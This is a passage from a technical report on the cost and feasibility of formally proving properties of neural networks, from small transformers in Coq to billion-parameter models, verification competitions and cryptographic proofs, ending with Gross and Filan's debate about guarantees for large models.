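| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% | 0.6 s |
| Sub-cubic, attention matrices never multiplied out | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 0.3 s |
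| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path with a crude error bound | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 0.3 s |

The brute-force figure implies about 8 million operations per sequence, which seems high. A direct count gives about 12,500 multiply-accumulates per sequence, so an efficient program might take about 18 hours in Coq instead of eight months. The cubic proof would still be thousands of times faster.

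Because the vocabulary is so small, the proofs with the lowest asymptotic complexity don't use fewer operations here. Their complexity formulas also all contain the term v²d, which comes from the part of the model that copies numbers. Gross and colleagues found no way to shorten the computation for that part.

### Structureless noise

The attention scores show why shorter proofs tend to give weaker bounds. They come from a product of four matrices, which is a 64 × 64 table. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, accounts for nearly all of the table. Its singular value, which measures its strength, is about 7,800, while the next largest is about 13. A table with only one such pattern can be described by 128 numbers instead of 4,096.

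The rest, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, looks random and doesn't seem to help the model. But it isn't zero, so a proof has to show that it doesn't hurt the model's accuracy. To avoid multiplying out the four matrices, they split each one into a simple part and a small remainder, then assumed that the remainders combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy guarantee was useless.

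For example, with vectors of length 32, each entry in a product of four matrices is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If every term has size 1 and a random sign, the sum usually has a size of around 181, the square root of 32,768. But a proof that uses only the sizes of the terms must allow for a sum as large as 32,768.

In this model, one can multiply out the matrices. Most networks have nonlinear functions between their matrices, and Gross told Filan that the work can then become equivalent to running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues speculate that often no short explanation exists for why small errors don't build up across layers.

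Gross suggested to Filan that further training could suppress noise that has no function. This wouldn't work for noise that comes from another useful part of the network, since removing it would damage that part. Checking a random sample of entries could support a statistical conclusion, but not a proof. Gross said he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs.

The computation for nonlinear layers can sometimes be shortened too. In a network that adds numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, Gross and several colleagues found that the hidden neurons together approximate an integral around the circle. This integral has the same value wherever it starts, so all possible answers reduce to a single case. The proof then mainly needs to show that the approximate integral is positive. This approach depends on a symmetry of the task, and it is unclear how much of it carries over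 to language.

Researchers also use the method to grade explanations, because better explanations give shorter proofs or tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a bound on the model's performance. Gross told Filan that his project had shifted toward this use because proofs are so hard to get.

### The cost of reading the weights

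A kernel can't check a theorem about a network's weights in fewer steps than it takes to read them, however well people understand the network, because the weights are part of the theorem's statement. Replacing the weights with a hash would shorten the statement, but someone would still have to read every weight to confirm that the hash matches the network.

Gross said the shortest proof one could aim for might have a length proportional to the number of parameters. The proofs in the table that use the fewest operations are well above this, at about two million for 8,320 parameters, or roughly 250 per parameter.

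Ordinary evaluation of a fully connected network uses each weight about once, which is close to the minimum computation needed to prove a claim about a single input. Understanding the network can therefore save a lot of computation only for claims about many inputs.

### Proofs from crosscoders

Finding the structure by hand took detailed study even for a model with 8,320 parameters. In his 2025 interview with Filan, Gross described a way to get much of it automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's internal values, at all layers together, as a combination of features. There can be many features, but only a few are active at once.

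A proof about the model's performance on a dataset would go as follows.

1. The certificate lists the active features for every item in the dataset. The checker doesn't have to find them.
2. The checker uses the features to reconstruct the values in the last layer and calculates the performance they imply. This skips all the earlier layers.
3. It reconstructs the values in the first layer and measures how far they are from the real ones.
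4. It bounds how much this difference can grow on its way through the model, one feature at a time.
5. It bounds how much each pair of features can affect each other.

The last step takes most of the compute, and the total is roughly the compute for one run of the model times the square of the number of features. With 10,000 features, that is about 100 million runs, so the proof would save compute only on a dataset with more items than that.

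Gross thought the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the number of features was close to the number of items in the dataset. The square of the number of features would then far exceed the number of items, so running the model on each item would take less computation. The project was about four weeks old at the time, and he was using the calculation to find out which features interact, not to complete a proof.

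### Circuits checked by a solver

Another way to reduce the computation is to prove something about only a small part of a network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verifies circuits, which keep a few of a model's connections and set the rest to zero. One claim is that a circuit chooses the right closing quotation mark, single or double, for every prompt on a fixed list. Other claims are that each of the circuit's connections matters for at least one prompt, and that neither irrelevant changes to the text nor small changes to the final vector affect the choice.

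The last of these covers infinitely many cases but has a simple test. Suppose the right answer leads by m points, and the output weights of the two answers are the vectors u and w. If each coordinate of the final vector changes by at most ε, the lead shrinks by at most

ε·(|u₁ − w₁| + … + |uₙ − wₙ|).

The choice is safe if m is larger than this.

Somani first verified circuits with three and six connections in a model of about 8,000 parameters, on two tasks with 128 inputs each. The larger experiment used a model the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters). Encoding the model's attention directly was impractical because attention multiplies unknown values by each other. Somani therefore removed the model's normalization layers, replaced two attention heads with fixed rules about tokens and their positions, and retrained only those heads' weights.

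The resulting circuit has three connections and passes through one early layer and one of the replaced heads. Checking all four properties on 1,280 prompts with exact fractions took 66.61 seconds. An earlier encoding took about 494 seconds to set up a single prompt. With the new encoding, the solver only does arithmetic on known numbers, without any search, and a proof assistant could in principle repeat that arithmetic by reflection.

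However, the proof covers very little of the model's behaviour. With both replaced heads switched off, the full model was still correct on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so the rest of the network can usually do the task without them. The claims also apply only to the listed prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list.

Finding a circuit in the model without replacing anything was harder. For a similar task with closing brackets, a pruned circuit that was right on all the prompts used to select it got 247 of 256 new ones right. A later attempt got 255, which could still support an accuracy bound but disproves the claim that the circuit is always right. Somani obtained a circuit with no errors on 512 new prompts only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

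## From small networks to billion-parameter transformers

None of the projects described so far has run a whole model as large as Somani's 124-million-parameter model in a proof assistant's kernel. The speeds Bertholon and colleagues measured in Coq make it possible to estimate how long this would take.

For a single-input claim, the time is

parameters × multiply-accumulates per parameter × time per multiply-accumulate,

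and the memory is

parameters × bytes per stored weight.

A transformer generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A dense transformer uses all its weights for every token, so each token takes about one multiply-accumulate per parameter.

### Time and memory for one token

These are the constants for four evaluators:

| Evaluator | Time per multiply-accumulate | Basis | Bytes per weight | Basis |
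|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in Isabelle | 1 ms | Assumed | 2,000 | Assumed |
| Coq bytecode, emulated floats | 6.6 µs | Measured | 100 | Assumed |
| Coq bytecode, hardware floats | 0.30 µs | Measured | 40 | Assumed |
| Coq native code, hardware floats | 0.10 µs | Measured | 40 | Assumed |

The measured times come from the matrix benchmark, not from a neural network. The time for rewriting is a guess that assumes 50 kernel inferences at 20 microseconds each. Coq's lazy conversion would probably be several times faster.

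The memory figures follow from how the systems store numbers. A weight imported into Isabelle has about 56 binary digits, each a symbol in an expression. In Coq, a list cell takes three 8-byte words and the float inside it takes two more, 40 bytes in total. An emulated float needs extra blocks for its mantissa and exponent.

Multiplying these constants by the number of parameters gives the following estimates for one token, or for one image in the case of a classifier:

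| Evaluator | 46 parameters | 100,000 | 124 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in Isabelle | 0.05 s, 92 kB | 100 s, 200 MB | 34 hours, 250 GB | 12 days, 2 TB |
| Bytecode, emulated floats | 0.3 ms, 5 kB | 0.7 s, 10 MB | 14 minutes, 12 GB | 1.8 hours, 100 GB |
| Bytecode, hardware floats | 14 µs, 2 kB | 0.03 s, 4 MB | 37 s, 5 GB | 5 minutes, 40 GB |
| Native code, hardware floats | 5 µs, 2 kB | 0.01 s, 4 MB | 12 s, 5 GB | 100 s, 40 GB |

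Every entry in this table is an extrapolation. The last column can be checked by hand, since a billion operations take about 2.8 hours at 10 microseconds each and 100 seconds at 100 nanoseconds each.

Native code in Coq would take about 100 seconds to generate a token from a billion-parameter model, about 100,000 times longer than a graphics processor, which takes roughly a millisecond. That wait is tolerable for a single token, but an answer of 500 tokens would take 14 hours. Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, would need 11 hours per token and 16 TB of memory.

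Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Jason Gross told Filan that this should make DeepSeek-V3 easier to prove things about than a dense model of the same size. DeepSeek-V3 has between 600 and 700 billion parameters, but he estimated that a proof about it should be about as long as one for a 40-billion-parameter model. At 40 billion parameters, native code would take a little over an hour per token.

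### Where a straight-line estimate fails

Before Coq can run a network, it has to parse, type-check and compile the weights. A billion weights written as decimals fill a file of about 12 GB. If each weight took 10 microseconds, which is a guess, this step would take 2.8 hours, more than 30 times as long as generating a token in bytecode. But Coq can save the checked weights and reuse them for every later theorem about the same network.

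Memory is likely to run out first. At 40 bytes each, a billion weights take up 40 GB in the evaluator, and the kernel also keeps its own copy of the expression that defines them. The computer that Bertholon and colleagues used had 16 GB. Even with enough memory, a large network may run more slowly than the measured speeds suggest. The largest benchmark matrix takes up about 6 MB, which fits in that computer's 8 MB processor cache. A large network's weights would have to come from main memory, where a fetch that the processor can't predict takes around 100 nanoseconds. That could double the time per multiply-accumulate in native code.

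Coq also depends on OCaml's garbage collector, which periodically follows every pointer to find memory no longer in use. A billion weights stored in lists occupy two billion blocks of memory. At an assumed 10 nanoseconds per block, each full pass would take 20 seconds, a fifth of the time native code takes for one token.

The work for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, so long prompts take much more computation. A transformer with 20 layers and vectors of length 2,048 has about a billion weights. Processing a 1,000-token prompt takes about 10¹² multiply-accumulates with the weights, or 28 hours in native code, and attention adds only 4%. At 100,000 tokens, attention takes four times as much work as the weights, and the total time is about 1.6 years.

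Softmax takes little time by comparison. If each layer has 16 attention heads, the last token of the 1,000-token prompt requires 320,000 exponentials. Even at 50 multiply-accumulates each, they would add less than 2% to the work for that token. Implementing softmax is harder because Coq has no primitive exponential, so someone has to write one and prove how accurate it is. Bertholon and colleagues suggested starting from CR-libm, a library of correctly rounded functions.

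### Ways to speed up the check

The simplest improvement is to check the layers in parallel. An untrusted program first runs the network and records the vector that each layer passes to the next. The theorem splits into 20 lemmas, each stating that one layer turns one recorded vector into the next. Separate processes can check these lemmas at the same time, and a short proof combines them. The total work stays the same, but the bytecode time for one token would fall from 5 minutes to about 15 seconds, and each process would load only about 2 GB of weights. For a long prompt, each combination of layer and token could have its own lemma.

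The recorded vectors have to match the kernel's results to the last bit. An ordinary program can produce matching vectors if it adds numbers in the same order as the kernel, but a graphics processor might not even repeat its own results. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that forcing exact repeatability slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors by 1.6% to 8.2%. Repeatability is much harder to achieve when several processors share the work of a single layer, where deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Even if the processor always adds in the same order, the kernel can reproduce its results only if someone knows that order.

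Small integers would mainly save memory. Seven 8-bit weights fit into one of Coq's 63-bit words, so a billion of them would take just over 1 GB in an array. They could also save time, because one multiplication can handle two weights. For example, to multiply both 2 and 3 by 5, one can compute

3,002 · 5 = 15,010

and read off 10 and 15. With 8-bit weights and inputs, a 63-bit word has room for two running sums of several thousand products each. This would halve the number of multiplications and additions, though the weights would then take 4 GB because each word holds only two of them.

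A kernel primitive that multiplies a whole matrix by a vector would speed up the check much more than faster arithmetic alone, because it would also avoid stepping through lists. In the native-code benchmark, additions and multiplications took only about a quarter of the time, so speeding up only those would gain little. At one nanosecond per multiply-accumulate, the speed of a simple compiled loop, a billion-parameter model would need about a second per token.

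However, users would have to trust more. A floating-point primitive would need an axiom specifying the order and rounding of every addition, and its optimised code would become part of the kernel. The axiom could be much simpler with integers because the order of additions doesn't matter.

### Why region claims grow faster

The computation needed for region claims grows faster than the network, partly because bounds get looser with depth. If each layer makes intervals three times wider, 20 layers make them about 3.5 billion times wider.

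In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split digit classifiers across two graphics processors to save memory. One of their methods replaced some of the linear bounds with intervals. With two layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds were practically unchanged, but they moved by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. The wider bounds were still valid, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything useful.

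Linear bounds are tighter but take far more computation. Suppose a fully connected network has a billion parameters and 160,000 hidden neurons. Bounding one neuron requires a pass back through all the layers before it, which is half the network on average. Computing lower and upper bounds for every neuron then takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ multiply-accumulates, or six months in native code, while running the network once takes 100 seconds. A transformer would also need bounds for products of unknown values and for softmax.

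If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. The cases can take far more memory than the weights, because the verifier stores an adjustable slope for each neuron in each case. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, a digit classifier had about 1.5 MB of weights and 1.5 GB of slopes. A transformer with about 75,000 parameters, or 0.3 MB of weights, used about 1 GB during ten rounds of case splitting.

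The search may also fail to finish. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. In preliminary tests, the verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and ran out of time on 2,994. At one noise level, the timeout rate was 14.33% for a wider network and 6.58% for a narrower one. At a higher noise level, width made almost no difference, so size alone doesn't determine difficulty.

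### The largest networks that verifiers have tried

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Its benchmark has 18 properties. Some let only one pixel change, and others let every pixel change. The next two groups of networks by size have up to 68 million parameters with only five inputs, and up to 67 million with only two. Many of the weights in the second group are zero. These are the sizes of the test problems, so they are only an upper limit on what the tools proved in the competition.

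The transformers were much smaller. The two in the image-classification benchmark have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. They were deliberately simplified, with fewer layers and attention heads and a simpler kind of normalization than usual. Both classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A separate image-generation benchmark includes larger networks with transformer components, but these are the networks with only five inputs.

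Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a completed proof for a competition network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. They say its weights take up about 95 MB, which would be about 24 million parameters if stored as float32. Ladner and colleagues list at most 3.8 million parameters for the networks in that benchmark, so one of the figures may be wrong or may count something else.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin also computed linear bounds for a network with about 1.07 billion weights, using 13.5 GB of memory on each of two graphics processors. The network had only one hidden layer, though, and they report memory use rather than a proved property. None of the tools described here has proved a useful region claim about a billion-parameter transformer.

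### Comparing the approaches

The table compares six ways to obtain a result about a network. "Largest case" refers to the projects described in these sections.

| Approach | How the cost grows | What must be trusted | What it establishes | Largest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in the kernel | Linear in parameters for one input, possibly exponential for a region | The kernel with its evaluators, plus axioms for hardware numbers | A theorem about the network as defined | Brucker and Stell, 131 parameters |
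| Compiled reflection | The same, but usually faster | Also the code generator, compiler and runtime | The same theorem | Brucker and Stell, 46 parameters with `eval` |
| Certificate with a verified checker | About one run of the network per case, with possibly exponentially many cases | The checker's proof and the software that runs it | A region claim | Desmartin and colleagues, about 13,000 parameters; Tobler and colleagues, 1.8 million weights without an outside certificate |
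| Postulate | Almost nothing in the proof assistant, possibly exponential for the verifier | The verifier, its solvers and all translations | A theorem about the whole system, if the postulate is true | Daggitt and colleagues, more than 20,000 nodes |
| Structural proof | Depends on the structure found, and at least linear in parameters | So far, an argument on paper and arithmetic in PyTorch | A minimum accuracy over all inputs | Gross and colleagues, 8,320 parameters |
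| Cryptographic proof | Long to produce, short to check | A cryptographic assumption and the checker | Strong evidence for one output, but not a theorem | Sun and colleagues, 13 billion parameters |

The cryptographic proofs cover the largest models by far, but producing them isn't necessarily faster than running a network in Coq. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an earlier system took about an hour to prove an inference by an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. By the estimate above, native code in Coq would need about 8 seconds per token for a model of that size, excluding the time to load its weights. But other people can check the cryptographic proof quickly, while every recheck in Coq repeats the whole calculation.

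Certificates are becoming more attractive as verifiers get easier to write. Over two months, two researchers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. If such a tool produces certificates, nobody has to read its code to trust its results. A user who instead adds a result as a postulate has to trust the tool. Another competitor, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after examining only a sample of inputs. Its developer openly calls these results unsound, but a user who turned one into a postulate would still be assuming something unproved.

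The approaches can also be combined. In one competition benchmark, safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then labels the list. In one version, the classifier must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The region to check for each sentence is the smallest box that contains the lists for several rewordings of that sentence. An interval check in Coq's bytecode would take about 2.4 milliseconds per box, if the intervals are tight enough to prove the claim.

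The benchmark's developers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. A proof about the filter would be tractable, but it wouldn't cover the language model that produces the filter's numerical inputs. If that model turned a new rewording into numbers outside the box, the theorem wouldn't apply to that rewording.

### The debate about very large models

Researchers disagree about whether cryptographic proofs can work for training the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite two sceptical assessments. Shavit wrote that such techniques can't efficiently handle long sequences of updates to billion-parameter models, and Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that the proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive.

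Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that these problems arise because existing systems replace floating-point numbers with finite-field arithmetic and prove a computation as a whole. They propose that the developer publish fingerprints of intermediate results during training. An auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would have to prove those steps correct in the graphics processor's actual number formats. They estimate that this would add less than 10% to the cost of training and that a prototype is about 36 months away. But their figures for models with 100 billion to a trillion parameters are targets, not measurements, and they list thirteen open problems.

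Checking a sample also gives a weaker result than a theorem. If a developer falsified 1% of the steps, an auditor who checked 500 random ones would have about a 0.7% chance of missing the fraud. The same audit would almost certainly miss a single wrong step among millions.

Gross doubts that short proofs about today's deployed models are possible. He told Filan that the bounds would probably become useless unless the proof essentially ran the model on every input and merged a few similar cases. He is more optimistic when the stakes are high enough to justify changing the model, for example by retraining it to fit a partial explanation, but he still expects the work to be very difficult.

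Gross's target is a proof whose length grows with the number of parameters plus the number of data points. Running a network on every data point takes time proportional to the product of the two. For a billion parameters and a million single-token data points, a computation that scales with the product would take about three years in native code, while one that scales with the sum would take about 100 seconds. He said his group came close to this target for part of a small network that performs arithmetic, but he has nothing comparable for a language model.

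Filan also objected that it isn't clear what one should prove about a large model. A guarantee about performance on training data wouldn't rule out a rare catastrophic answer. Gross replied that proving even a weak property could be useful. For example, one could try to prove that a second model would classify the output as harmless for any input up to a certain length. That classification might be unreliable, but a short proof would show which parts of the first model affected it. Filan pointed out that covering so many inputs would make a short proof harder to find.

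For systems that need firm guarantees, Gross would rather prove things about a model's outputs than about the model. A language model could write a conventional program together with a proof that the program is correct, and only the program would run in the critical system. Filan doubted that this would always be enough. He argued that aircraft still have pilots and airports still have controllers because people handle some situations better than any program engineers know how to write and verify. Gross allowed that some critical systems might need a complicated model. For those, he would first simplify the model and then have an AI write a new version that works on the same principles but is easier to prove things about.
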